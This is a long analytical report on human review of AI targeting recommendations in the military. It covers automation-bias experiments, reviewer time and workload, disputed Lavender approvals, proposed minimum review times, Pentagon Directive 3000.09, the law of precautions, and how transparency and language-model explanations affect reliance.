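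People who feel less responsible for a decision may put less effort into checking the AI's advice. Their feeling may also be accurate, since the AI did contribute to the decision. Finding that people both felt less responsible and followed more wrong advice does not show that one caused the other. To test that, researchers would have to change how responsible people feel, for example by telling half of them that they must justify each decision afterwards, and compare how many errors each group catches.

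A commander who feels that the software made the choice has the same legal duties as one who feels fully responsible. A force that relies on human reviewers to take those duties seriously has reason to measure both how responsible the reviewers feel and how often they catch errors.

### Approving a strike on human or machine advice

The largest experiments come from Israel. In *Black Box Warfare* (Journal of Conflict Resolution, 2026), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a close replica of an AI decision support system used in military targeting and tested how it affected decisions in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The project plan, University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, did not predict whether participants would defer to AI because it seemed objective, or prefer human analysts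 because they worried about the AI's limits and about who would answer for its mistakes.

*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports an experiment in which participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from a decision support system. The gap was particularly large when the strike was likely to cause heavy civilian harm. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias. Shereshevsky stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations, but he also points out that legal and ethical scholars have often assumed, without evidence, that people defer to AI in targeting.

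The result could arise even if participants' trust in the software stayed the same as the expected harm rose. Suppose they believe that human analysts are right about 95 percent of targets and the software about 90 percent. The odds that a target is valid are then 19 to 1 for the analysts and 9 to 1 for the software. If a wrongful strike is five times worse than a missed one, approval requires odds above 5 to 1, and both qualify. If it is twelve times worse, approval requires odds above 12 to 1, and only the analysts' qualify. The same small difference in trust would therefore affect the decision only in the second case. The result still matters for predicting what reviewers will do, but it may reflect a higher standard of evidence in serious cases more than a special dislike of AI.

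The experiments compared how often people approved strikes recommended by human analysts and by AI. This comparison is a good way to test whether people treat a machine differently from a person, but it does little to show whether they check the recommendations. If reviewers approved 95 percent of strikes recommended by analysts and 85 percent of those recommended by software, they would show algorithm aversion even if they had examined almost none of them. To detect automatic approval, an experiment would need to include strikes that a careful reviewer should reject and count how many people approved them. A lower approval rate for AI recommendations is not necessarily a mistake, since some of the rejected recommendations may have been wrong.

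Shereshevsky reports that giving participants more detail eliminated the gap between human and machine advice. The abstract, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, makes the weaker claim that "explainable AI" features, which show some of the basis for a recommendation, reduced the aversion and encouraged more thoughtful evaluation. A reader commenting on the post wrote that the second experiment showed three pieces of source data with each strike. If only the second experiment included these data, as the comment suggests, the two experiments may have differed in other ways that also affected the gap.

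Information that makes people approve more AI recommendations is useful if it helps them recognise the right ones, but harmful if it makes every recommendation look better supported. Approval rates alone cannot show which has happened, so an explanation that removes people's aversion to AI recommendations could still increase over-reliance.

The same reader reported that approval was higher among men, people with conservative politics and people who felt more vengeful towards the adversary. If that summary is accurate, a reviewer's own attitudes affect how much scrutiny a strike receives, whoever recommended it. Two reviewers who share such attitudes would then be less of a check on each other than two independent reviewers would be.

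### Image labels in simple scenes

In 2024, researchers at the University of New South Wales in Canberra tested vision AI, software that detects objects in an image, tracks them and labels them with words such as "person" or "vehicle". It gives no advice on whether to shoot. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, an Australian Army paper by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026), describes simulated battlefield scenes in which participants chose whether to shoot, with or without these labels. Participants answered open-ended questions immediately afterwards. Australian Defence Force Academy experts helped design the scenes, and the labels came from Athena AI, a commercially available system.

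The labels had no significant effect on participants' choices in fairly simple situations where participants trusted their own eyes. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues conclude that some ethical concerns about vision AI are premature, and that some hopes that it will improve ethical decisions may be unfounded. The concerns they discuss include over-reliance and "moral deskilling", the loss of moral judgement through lack of practice.

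An ideal decision-maker would often have ignored the labels too. Suppose a participant sees a man raise a rifle, which multiplies the odds that he is a threat by 100. A box marked "person" around him adds almost nothing. Even a wrong "hostile" or "harmless" label, worth 15.7 to 1, would not outweigh evidence of 100 to 1. The result therefore fits the override rule, but it is weak evidence of how participants would treat a label on a blurred figure at dusk, when their own evidence might be worth only 2 to 1.

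What a null result shows also depends on how large an effect the experiment could have detected. "No significant effect" means that any difference was small enough to be due to chance, and a small difference could still matter over thousands of decisions. In an article on similar experiments, the Australian Army Research Centre concludes more narrowly that researchers should stop assuming people always give some weight to what a decision support system shows them. The Centre adds that earlier work measured AI's effect on moral decisions only through surveys, whereas participants in these experiments had to act in realistic simulations.

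A display that people ignore takes up space and attention even when it causes no errors. It may also lead a commander to believe that the software is preventing mistakes when it has no effect on what people do.

### From a short experiment to routine approval

These experiments suggest that military personnel do not automatically accept whatever a machine recommends. The cadets usually kept a correct answer when the AI contradicted it, the Israeli participants approved fewer strikes when the advice came from software, and the Australian experiment found no detectable effect of the labels. The Belgian results support a weaker concern, that advice leads some people into errors they would otherwise have avoided.

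Even the cadets' low rate could matter in practice. If software labels 1,000 contacts hostile and 60 of those labels are wrong, people who follow wrong advice 8.3 percent of the time would make about five mistaken identifications because of the software, plus others through their own errors.

Automatic approval may also develop too slowly for a short experiment to detect. In the West Point test, half the advice was wrong and there were only ten rounds. An officer using software that is right 94 percent of the time would see, on average, 16 correct recommendations for every wrong one, and would have a 54 percent chance of seeing no errors in ten recommendations. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when an aid was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Software that officers have come to trust over several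 weeks could therefore produce more over-reliance than an unfamiliar aid in a short survey. The same survey could not measure errors of omission, because participants never had the chance to notice a threat that the AI had missed.

Fatigue could have a similar effect. A cadet who compares wing tips carefully for 12 minutes may not do so in the eighth hour of a watch. Press accounts of Israeli targeting in Gaza describe approvals in as little as 20 seconds. These accounts don't necessarily contradict the Israeli experiments, because people can be wary of AI when a researcher asks them to consider a strike and still approve quickly when more strikes are waiting. People may also take more care in an experiment because they know someone is studying them.

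No participant risked being killed by a missile after rejecting a correct warning, as an air-defence crew would. That risk gives a crew good reason to accept weaker evidence of an attack, so experiments may underestimate how often people act on a hostile label when they are the target. The Israeli scenarios more closely match decisions about striking a distant building, where the danger falls mostly on people other than the reviewer.

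Commanders can also cause otherwise careful people to rely too much on software. Kahn and colleagues warn that personnel could be instructed under standing procedures to trust software more than its accuracy warrants. An officer who follows such a procedure may accept wrong advice without any automation bias, and training that officer to be more sceptical would not remove the cause. The researchers suggest testing this with teams in a laboratory. They also recommend repeating their experiment with sergeants, other services and more experienced officers, since cadets have never had to tell a commander that a recommended target looks wrong.

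Careful review of each recommendation may also fail to limit how much force an army uses. Shereshevsky gives the example of analysts who find a hundred lawful targets in a year and software that finds fifty a day. If reviewers were wary of the software and approved its targets at four-fifths of the rate for the analysts' targets, they would still approve 146 times as many strikes, provided they had time to consider them all.

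## Setting the time and workload for human review

Someone who checks recommendations carefully in an experiment may be unable to do so on duty, because the chance to act passes too soon or too many other recommendations are waiting. The enemy often determines how soon the chance passes, but the reviewer's own side decides how many recommendations the software sends and how many people review them.

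### Scarce time by nature and by choice

*Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) distinguishes between inherent shortages of time, which events impose, and induced ones, which commanders create by expecting people to keep pace with the software. Nuclear early warning is the paper's example of an inherent shortage, since a missile usually takes less than 30 minutes from launch to impact. For an induced shortage, it cites Israeli targeting in Gaza, as press investigations have described it.

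A designer can tell an inherent shortage of time from a chosen one by asking what would happen if the decision came a minute later. The shortage is inherent if a missile would already have hit the ship, but if the only result would be a longer queue, someone chose the pace and can change it. Many cases are mixed. A warship's crew cannot slow an incoming missile, but the navy can give them more time by posting a radar aircraft beyond the ship's horizon.

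Time to decide is inherently short, and Amoroso and colleagues doubt that fast software would give leaders more of it in nuclear warning. The software could save time on analysing sensor data, but leaders would have to check its alarms, which could take as long as the software had saved. They would need to check because a system's overall accuracy does not reveal whether a particular alarm is true. The software may also make mistakes that no person would make, and it may be unable to show how it reached its answer.

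The argument shows only that checking the software's alarms may use up the time it saves. Leaders would also check a warning from human analysts, so only the extra checking time reduces the gain. If the software cuts the analysis from five minutes to one, and its alarms take three minutes longer to check than an analyst's, leaders still gain a minute. If they take six minutes longer, leaders lose two. Skipping the check to save time would be unreasonable, because real nuclear attacks are so rare that nearly every alarm will be false, even from an excellent detector.

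According to investigations that Amoroso and colleagues cite, software raised one targeting division's output in Gaza from 50 targets a year to 100 a day. An anonymous source compared the work to a factory and said superiors judged staff by how many targets they produced. Reviewing 100 targets a day does not in itself require hurrying, since thirteen people working eight hours each could spend an hour on every target. If reviewers had much less time than that, the cause was a decision about staffing or about how many targets to strike.

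Incentives can shorten a review further. Amoroso and colleagues point out that an operator who wrongly overrides the software will probably take the blame personally, whereas one who accepts bad advice can blame the software. This gives reviewers a reason to approve quickly even when they have time to check.

### How workload fixes the review time

A rule that every recommendation must get a minute of review has no effect unless there are enough people to provide it. If reviewers do nothing else, the time available in seconds is

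review time = 3,600 × number of reviewers / recommendations per hour

At 200 recommendations an hour, one reviewer has 18 seconds for each. A rule requiring 60 seconds per recommendation would create 12,000 seconds of work an hour. That is equivalent to 3.33 reviewers working without pause, so at least four would be needed.

Four may still be too few, because recommendations do not arrive at even intervals. Agner Erlang's formula for how long callers wait at a telephone exchange also applies here. The figures below assume that 200 recommendations an hour arrive at random moments, and that review times vary randomly around an average of one minute (an exponential distribution).

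| Reviewers | Share of time busy | Average wait before review starts | Recommendations that wait over a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 83% | 59 s | 34% |
| 5 | 67% | 12 s | 6% |
| 6 | 56% | 3 s | 1% |

With four reviewers, a typical recommendation spends as long in the queue as it does under review. Six reviewers keep the queue short because they are busy only 56 percent of the time, though a manager who sees them idle may want to remove two of them. Bursts lengthen the wait. If a satellite pass produces 40 recommendations at once, four reviewers who take a minute over each will need ten minutes to review them all.

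Three reviewers can't keep up under the minute rule. They can handle 180 recommendations an hour, so the backlog grows by 20 an hour and reaches 160 at the end of an eight-hour watch. A recommendation that arrives then would wait 53 minutes. The reviewers can avoid a backlog by spending 54 seconds on each recommendation instead of 60, which seems a small change. If the software's output then doubles, they would have to cut the time to 27 seconds to avoid a backlog. Review time can fall this way without anyone ordering it or changing the written rule.

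Hill and Gerras, who teach at the US Army War College, expect overloaded decision-makers to improvise. They may approve recommendations in bundles, so that one decision covers many targets they have not examined, or accept whatever the software recommends. They may also change its settings without permission, for instance by lowering the priority of some decisions, hiding detail or letting the software handle more cases on its own. All of these clear the queue of decisions, so a supervisor who looks only at its length will think the problem is solved. Hill and Gerras base this prediction on psychology and an episode of *I Love Lucy* in which two women hide chocolates they cannot wrap fast enough, not on measurements.

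Reviewers could use their time better by dividing it unequally. If 150 of the 200 recommendations need only ten seconds each, a reviewer with one hour has 42 seconds for each of the other 50. The extra time should go to cases where a check could change the decision, which are not always those where the software reports low confidence. If reviewers sorted by confidence, they would spend only ten seconds on each of the mistakes the software made with the most confidence.

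The number of reviewers needed also changes when the software is used in a new place. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy advocacy group, reports that Maven's image recognition worked poorly in Ukraine at first because its training images came from American operations in Afghanistan. If accuracy falls from 94 to 80 percent, the number of wrong recommendations among 200 rises from 12 to 40. A team that was large enough in one theatre may then be too small in another, even though the number of recommendations is the same.

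### The disputed twenty-second approvals

The best-known figure for a very short review comes from an investigation of Lavender, an Israeli system, which the magazines +972 and Local Call published in April 2024. Anonymous Israeli intelligence officers told the magazines that Lavender was software that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, and had "zero added value as a human". According to the investigation, as Amoroso and colleagues relay it, the officers used those seconds mainly to check that the target was male, although they knew that about 10 percent of the people Lavender marked had been marked in error.

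The Israeli military rejected this account in a statement to the *Guardian*, saying it did not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack, and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. In December 2024 the *Washington Post* reported, citing an Israeli intelligence official, that an officer had to sign off on any recommendation from the military's data-processing systems.

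The two sides disagree about what Lavender was for, but they may both be partly right about the review. A rule can require an independent examination while some officers under pressure spend 20 seconds on it. The official's account of a signature does not settle the matter, because an officer can sign after 20 seconds or after an hour. Records of how long each approval took could settle it, but the military has not published them. Without them, the 20-second figure remains an allegation by people who say they did the work, and nobody can tell from it how common such approvals were.

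If the allegation is true, what the officer checks matters more than how long the check takes. Confirming that a target is male catches an error only when the software has marked a woman, and spending 20 minutes on it would catch no more errors. To identify a man whom the software had wrongly linked to a militant group, the officer would have to look at the evidence for the link.

The size of the queue suggests why an officer might not spend longer on each target. Hill and Gerras quote another officer from the investigation, who said that there were always another 36,000 targets waiting. Approving 36,000 targets at 20 seconds each takes 200 hours. At ten minutes each, it takes 6,000 hours, or 25 eight-hour days for 30 people.

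### A five-second minimum

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require at least five seconds between a machine's lethal recommendation and the engagement. The requirement would apply by default to attacks on people, vehicles, ships and aircraft. Systems that intercept incoming munitions, such as those that protect tanks from rockets, would be exempt. The group's longer policy paper adds that operational commanders could waive the minimum when a mission required it, provided that Congress was notified. The military services and commanders could set longer times, and the group describes five seconds as necessary but not sufficient for human judgement.

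A minimum of this kind would stop a system from firing the moment it makes a recommendation, and anyone who wanted to remove the pause would have to justify it. It would do little about heavy workloads, because one person could still approve 720 recommendations an hour at five seconds each. The 20-second approvals alleged in Gaza would have been four times as long as required. Two people could share the 1,000 targeting decisions an hour that Army leaders hope for and still comply, with 7.2 seconds for each decision.

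The proposal also measures elapsed time rather than a reviewer's attention. If six recommendations appear together and their five-second periods run at the same time, one reviewer has less than a second for each. If the periods run one after another, the last target waits 30 seconds. A law would have to specify whether the periods can overlap.

Exempting incoming munitions from the minimum review time creates another problem, because software may decide whether something is a munition. In 2003, a Patriot computer classified a British Tornado as an incoming missile. If the exemption had relied on that classification, the minimum would not have applied to the Tornado, an aircraft it was meant to protect. A designer could avoid this by basing the exemption on the time left before impact, or on evidence other than the classification under review.

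In its account of Patriot, Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that an operator cannot process a recommendation and override it when an engagement lasts ten seconds or less. If that is right, the five-second minimum it proposes for review is also too short. The group answers that the minimum is deliberately conservative and would only preserve some possibility of intervention. That is a reasonable defence of a legal minimum, but an operations room that adopted five seconds as its standard review time would be misreading the proposal.

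### What the driver studies measured

The group derives its number from research on how quickly people understand a situation. It states that people need at least about three seconds to build even minimal situation awareness, continue to gain substantially until about seven seconds, and benefit less from further time. The source is a driving experiment, *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (Lu, Coster and de Winter, 2017).

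In that experiment, 34 people watched animated clips of motorway traffic from a driver's viewpoint, with four or six other cars around their own. The clips lasted 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds. After each one, participants placed the other cars on a plan of the road and indicated whether each was moving faster or slower than theirs. They made no driving decisions and had no time limit for placing the cars.

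How long they needed depended on what they had to report:

- The sideways position of the cars, which mostly meant which lane they were in, improved between one and three seconds and not measurably after that.
- The number of cars was about as accurate after seven seconds as after 20.
- Errors in the cars' positions levelled off by about 12 seconds.
- Judgements of relative speed were still improving between 12 and 20 seconds.

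These results fit the three- and seven-second marks only for the simplest parts of the task. The experiment did not test the proposed minimum directly, because nobody watched a five-second clip. It also does not show that people understand nothing in under three seconds, since the only shorter clip lasted one second. Lu and colleagues write that they cannot recommend one lead time for all situations, because the time people need depends strongly on how complex the traffic is.

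The speed judgements are the most relevant to air defence, because an officer who needs to know whether a contact is closing or descending also has to detect change, and change takes time to appear. In the Vincennes case, the airliner would have climbed only about 150 feet in five seconds. A display that plots recent altitude can show a climb at once, so using one may shorten this part of the review.

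Other driving experiments come closer to a real decision. Lu and colleagues describe a simulator study by Mok and others in which few people got safely past a hazard when they had two seconds to take control from the car, while people with five or eight seconds did considerably better. Of these studies, this one best supports choosing five seconds over two. But Lu and colleagues also describe work by Samuel and others in which drivers needed at least eight seconds to notice a hidden pedestrian hazard as reliably as when they had been driving all along. Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020) summarise earlier research as showing that visually distracted drivers need about seven seconds to regain situation awareness.

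A single review time is also hard to set because people differ in speed. In a study by Eriksson and Stanton, reported by EE World, drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over from automation when there was no emergency. They could choose their own pace, so the slowest drivers may have been able to respond faster. But a time based on the average driver would still be too short for many others.

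The driving results could overstate or understate the time needed for military review. An air-defence officer may have followed a contact for several minutes before the recommendation appears, so may need less time than a driver who has been looking at a phone. But the participants in the 2017 experiment were young people at an engineering university, who knew they would have to reproduce the scene and had no other task. Lu and colleagues warn that their times may be too low even for drivers. An officer also has to decide what a contact intends, a judgement the participants did not have to make about the cars.

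### What the ten-second study measured

The proposal also uses ten seconds as an upper mark, beyond which waiting could do real harm. The evidence comes from *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification* (Bryant and Smith, 2011), a Canadian defence research report. In its second experiment, 24 volunteers, all research staff or students, guarded a checkpoint in a modified computer game. Figures walked into view one at a time, and the volunteers had to shoot enemies and spare friends. A hand-held map showed the positions of friendly soldiers.

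In some rounds, the map showed where friendly soldiers had been ten seconds earlier. Volunteers shot significantly more friendly soldiers in those rounds than in the others, but hit enemies about as often. They shot friendly soldiers at much the same rate whether or not they had been warned about the delay.

This finding is about old information, not waiting. An officer who watches a live radar track for ten seconds has newer information at the end than at the start. Bryant and Smith did not analyse response times, because they could not tell when a volunteer had first noticed a figure. They also called the ten-second delay "somewhat arbitrary" and tested no other, so the experiment cannot show that harm begins at ten seconds.

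It does support requiring a limit on the age of the data behind a recommendation. If software takes ten seconds to combine its sources and an officer reviews the result for another ten, the officer may be approving a recommendation based on data that is 20 seconds old. Extra review time could then make the decision worse unless the display keeps updating. The failure of the warning suggests that displaying the age of the data may not be enough.

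A designer can set a better review time by working from the particular decision than by adopting three, five or ten seconds from these studies. The time has to cover reading the recommendation, making the check most likely to expose an error, and responding. If an altitude history takes eight seconds to load and four to read, a five-second review cannot include it.

### The case for speed

A force may have good reasons not to add time for review. In inherently short engagements, the delay endangers the people the reviewer is trying to protect. Suppose a ship's radar first detects a low-flying missile 27 kilometres away. At 300 metres a second, the missile arrives in 90 seconds, and a five-second pause for review uses 6 percent of that time. At 900 metres a second, it arrives in 30 seconds, and the pause uses 17 percent. The crew must also leave time for the interceptor to fly, so the pause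 takes up an even larger share of the time they can use. On land, soldiers who have called for a strike on a position that is firing at them stay under fire during the review.

An opponent that decides faster can shoot first or move before the attack arrives. Americans for Responsible Innovation concedes that a five-second minimum would be a disadvantage if China or Russia fielded systems that engaged at machine speed, but argues that American forces already work with delays in their communications and computing. That argument is weak on its own, because a new pause would add to those delays.

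A few seconds of review change which side fires first only when both sides are almost equally fast. Suppose one side needs 60 seconds to fire, including a five-second review. If its opponent needs 50 seconds, the first side fires second even without the review. If the opponent needs 57, removing the review lets the first side fire first. When the whole process takes hours, even a ten-minute review will seldom make a side fire too late, unless the target is about to move.

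Hill and Gerras argue against requiring human approval for every decision in high-intensity war. When thousands of sensors and unmanned weapons depend on one another, a late approval delays the actions that follow, and recommendations become outdated while awaiting approval. Human control could become nominal, since overloaded people would defer to the software anyway. Hill and Gerras add that a machine designed to take account of risks to people might choose more humanely than a person using an ordinary decision aid, but they do not test this claim.

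Their reasoning is strongest when the enemy sets the pace and the harm from each error is limited, as when a ship under attack shoots at several incoming missiles. It is weaker when a headquarters creates its own workload, because a commander can strike fewer buildings in a day or assign more reviewers, whereas they assume that nobody can slow the flow of decisions. Those measures do less to solve the communications problem. Americans for Responsible Innovation accepts that an unmanned weapon cut off by jamming must either act by itself or stop, and notes that nobody can correct its mistakes while it is cut off.

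An accurate machine may protect civilians as well as troops, so a review that rejects many correct recommendations can also cause harm. As in the earlier worked example, whether the pause is worthwhile depends on how many errors reviewers catch, how often the chance to act is lost during the delay, and how bad each outcome is.

### The 2026 campaign against Iran

Admiral Cooper set out the command's policy on human review in the American campaign against Iran when he said that people would always make the final decision on what to shoot. His statement did not include the number of reviewers, the time per recommendation or the share of recommendations they rejected.

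Press reports are more specific about which software the military used. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites a *Washington Post* report of 4 March 2026 that the campaign used Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, inside the Maven system. The group also states that AI has sped up the production of targets, but it cites an article from 2014 and a report from 2016, which are too old to be evidence about Iran.

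The most serious allegation is that hurried approval of AI recommendations led to attacks on civilians. On 11 March, senators wrote to the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, to ask about the bombing of a school and civilian casualties in Iran. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites the letter in describing targeting mistakes in the campaign, and says it remains unclear whether analysts can properly assess the software's recommendations. The senators were asking for information, so their letter does not establish what caused the deaths. A strike can hit a school because software mislabelled the building, a person used an old map, or a weapon missed.

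To connect a mistaken strike to a failure of review, an investigator would need to know whether software recommended the target, what the reviewer could see, how long the reviewer had and what else was in the queue. Neither Cooper's statement nor the group's paper gives this information for any strike. The claims that humans made the final decisions and that they had no time to judge could both be true.

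### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Developers must test the systems under realistic conditions. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see what the system is doing, and switch its functions on and off. Some autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. This approval is not required for certain supervised systems that defend crewed ships and bases against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. Such attacks are the clearest case in which time is inherently short.

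The directive does not set a minimum review time. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that "appropriate" is so vague that an operator could satisfy the requirement by glancing at a recommendation and approving it. The vagueness has a purpose, since intercepting a missile and bombing a building require different kinds of judgement. But it leaves an inspector with no standard for deciding whether a particular review was too short.

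Whether the directive covers a recommendation depends partly on whether the software that made it is part of a weapon system. The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon system includes systems that identify possible targets and point them out to an operator, so it can apply to identification software built into an air-defence system such as Aegis. A separate program that ranks targets for a headquarters is not a weapon system, a gap that Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe. The directive may therefore cover the guided missile used in a strike but not the software that proposed the strike.

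The presidential memorandum of June 2026 allowed 90 days for an update to the directive, and that period ended on 3 September. Anyone applying the directive should therefore confirm which version is in force before relying on the 2023 wording.

### What the law on precautions requires

The law of armed conflict applies to decisions made with any kind of software. Article 57 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful. They must take feasible precautions to limit harm to civilians, and must not launch an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes clear that the target is not lawful. The United States and Israel have not joined the protocol, but both accept that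 they must take feasible precautions. The Pentagon's law of war manual, as revised in 2023, directs commanders to presume that people and objects are protected from attack unless the available information indicates otherwise.

These duties therefore cover decision support even where Directive 3000.09 does not. A commander cannot delegate them to the software, and a person's approval alone does not fulfill them. Amoroso and colleagues argue that existing law can be read to require meaningful human control over such systems. In their view, such control means that people can assess whether the software's conclusions are true and foresee the effects of acting on them. They would like a treaty to state this requirement explicitly, or national military manuals to do so if states cannot agree on a treaty.

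No article sets a minimum review time, because what is "feasible" depends on the circumstances. States commonly take the word to mean what is practically possible at the time, including military considerations. A crew with 20 seconds before a missile hits cannot be expected to make a check that takes a minute. A headquarters that gives its reviewers 20 seconds to meet a target of several hundred strikes has a weaker case that longer review was not feasible, since it could have added reviewers or postponed some of the strikes. The distinction between inherent and induced scarcity bears directly on whether more verification was feasible, though it is not itself a legal rule.

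Amoroso and colleagues conclude that the practice reported in Gaza breached the duty of precaution, and that accepting a known error rate of about 10 percent meant accepting attacks on people who were not lawful targets. Their conclusion depends on reports that the Israeli military disputes. The law sets no maximum error rate. A rate of 10 percent or even 2 percent could be unlawful if a feasible check would have caught many of the errors. A court or an investigator would have to ask what further information the reviewer could have obtained, how long that would have taken, and why there was no time to get it.

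## Designing and testing the review

A reviewer with enough time can still accept a wrong recommendation if the evidence against it is hard to find, or if checking it takes more button presses than accepting it. A designer decides when the recommendation appears, what appears beside it, and what the reviewer must do before accepting it. Most of these choices take some review time, and several help people accept good recommendations without helping them catch bad ones.

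### Judging before seeing the advice

If reviewers record their own identification before seeing the software's label, the label cannot influence how they look at the evidence, and an investigator can later see whether they changed their minds. However, if an officer has twenty seconds, the unaided judgement might take twelve of them.

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, had 27 people solve visual puzzles on their own before seeing an AI model's answer. Participants were right 37 percent of the time at first and 50 percent after seeing the AI's answer. The experimenters had told them that the AI was right about 76 percent of the time, so they could probably have gained much more by adopting its answers. Each extra point of confidence in their first answer, on a five-point scale, cut the odds of switching to a conflicting AI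 answer by about 42 percent. Resisting advice when confident makes sense only if confidence reflects accuracy, and these participants rated their confidence at 3.7 out of 5 while getting most puzzles wrong.

In the team's second experiment, participants saw the AI's answer together with the puzzle. The AI was right 60 percent of the time, and participants scored between 54 and 61 percent, compared with 25 percent for people working alone. Their scores were much closer to the AI's accuracy than those of participants in the first experiment, who answered before seeing the AI's answer, though the two experiments also differed in other ways.

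Reviewers who make their own judgement before seeing the software's recommendation can rely on it too little when the software is much better than they are. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites research in which people discounted advice more when it was further from their first judgement. However, clinicians in one study moved towards an algorithm's estimate even when they strongly disagreed with it.

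Asking for a first judgement before showing the software's recommendation best suits reviewers who are about as accurate as the software and have minutes to decide. When time is shorter, a designer could ask for a first judgement on one contact in twenty, chosen at random. If each judgement takes twelve seconds, this would add an average of 0.6 seconds per contact and still record how often reviewers change their judgement after seeing the recommendation.

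### Showing the reasons and the raw data

Researchers use "transparency" to mean how much of the basis for a recommendation a display shows. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, tested transparency with 131 students. For each of 200 missions, the students had up to 25 seconds to choose between two uncrewed vehicles. Software recommended one and was right 75 percent of the time. A map always showed the raw data, including each vehicle's travel time, its fuel use, and hazards such as rain along its route.

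In half the missions, the only information added to the display was the weight the software gave each factor. In the other half, the display also showed which vehicle the software rated better on each factor, which hazards the software had counted, and how much it had added or subtracted for each hazard.

| | Low transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|
| **Accepted correct advice** | 86% | 91% |
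| **Rejected wrong advice** | 72% | 73% |
| **Mean time for correct decisions** | 11.7 s | 10.7 s |

Higher transparency raised overall accuracy from about 82.5 to 86.5 percent, saved a second per decision, and lowered the workload participants reported. During practice missions without advice, they were right about 83 percent of the time and took 14 seconds per decision, so the less transparent aid mainly saved them time.

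The extra information did not help participants catch errors, even though the errors were visible. When the software overlooked a hazard, the hazard's symbol was missing from its graph but still present on the map. Participants had to compare the two to notice this, and many may have used the graph instead of the map. A visible mistake also did not prove that the recommendation was wrong, because the experiment included some missions in which the software miscalculated but still chose the better vehicle.

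More reliable software may make people less likely to look for such mistakes. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) gave 193 people an aid that was right either 65 or 90 percent of the time. People under-relied more on the less reliable aid and over-relied more on the more reliable one. Greater transparency eliminated the extra under-reliance but did not reduce the extra over-reliance. Some studies in the systematic review *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* had more favourable results, with people accepting more correct advice and rejecting more wrong advice when they could see more of its basis.

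A designer should make it quick for the reviewer to check the software's reasons against the raw data. If the software gives "descending" as a reason for a hostile label, the contact's recent altitude should appear beside that word, as it did on the Navy's TADMUS prototype.

Explaining the software before the work starts takes no review time. In their first ship-navigation experiment, Pharmer and colleagues told 72 students that the aid took account of the rule to pass behind the other ship. Participants followed 61 percent of its correct recommendations to break that rule, compared with 48 percent in an earlier study of an aid that ignored the rule. They followed less of its wrong advice, 68 percent compared with 85 percent. But the experiment had no control group, and the aid had also changed, so the explanation may not account for the whole difference.

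### Explanations written by language models

A language model can write a fluent explanation for almost any recommendation, including a wrong one. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) showed 320 people GPT-4o's predictions about whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a certain amount. Some saw only the prediction, and others also saw an explanation in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

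The explanations did not measurably change accuracy, but people followed the predictions more often when a neutral explanation came with them. In an analysis not planned in advance, reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones. Another experiment needs to confirm this result, which would explain why relying more on a model that was usually right did not measurably improve accuracy. It also shows why an explanation is not necessarily useful just because people accept the advice more often, as they did in the Israeli targeting experiment.

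People who saw the extremely persuasive explanations took longest to respond. The researchers began timing only after the full text had appeared word by word, so the real delay was longer than they measured. At four words a second, a typical reading speed, reading a 60-word explanation would take 15 of an officer's 20 seconds.

Written explanations can help with verbal problems. In a third experiment, Cohen and colleagues gave 80 people logic questions from the American law school admission test, along with an AI model's answers, 60 percent of which were right. People who saw only the answers corrected 27.5 percent of the model's errors and scored 48.5 percent overall. Those who also saw the model's explanations corrected 47.5 percent of its errors and scored 72.5 percent. With the visual puzzles, people given explanations corrected 16 percent of the errors, while people who saw the probability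 the model gave each answer corrected 37.5 percent, though that difference could be due to chance.

One possible reason is that readers can find the faulty step in a written argument by reading it carefully, but they have to check a description of a picture against the picture itself. If so, explanations may be more useful to a military lawyer reviewing the case for a strike than to an officer watching a radar track. These experiments included neither task, and even the people explanations helped most missed more than half of the model's errors.

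### Showing confidence case by case

A confidence display should tell reviewers which recommendations to check. They can read it in almost no time and spend any extra time on the doubtful cases. In the uncrewed-vehicle experiment, Tatasciore and colleagues showed about half the participants whether the software was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. Participants knew that "highly" confident advice was right 90 percent of the time and "somewhat" confident advice 60 percent.

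Participants used the confidence labels, but their decisions were no better overall. They rejected 74 percent of the software's wrong advice when the label showed moderate confidence, compared with 64 percent when it showed high confidence. But they also accepted less of its correct advice at moderate confidence, 87 percent compared with 91 percent.

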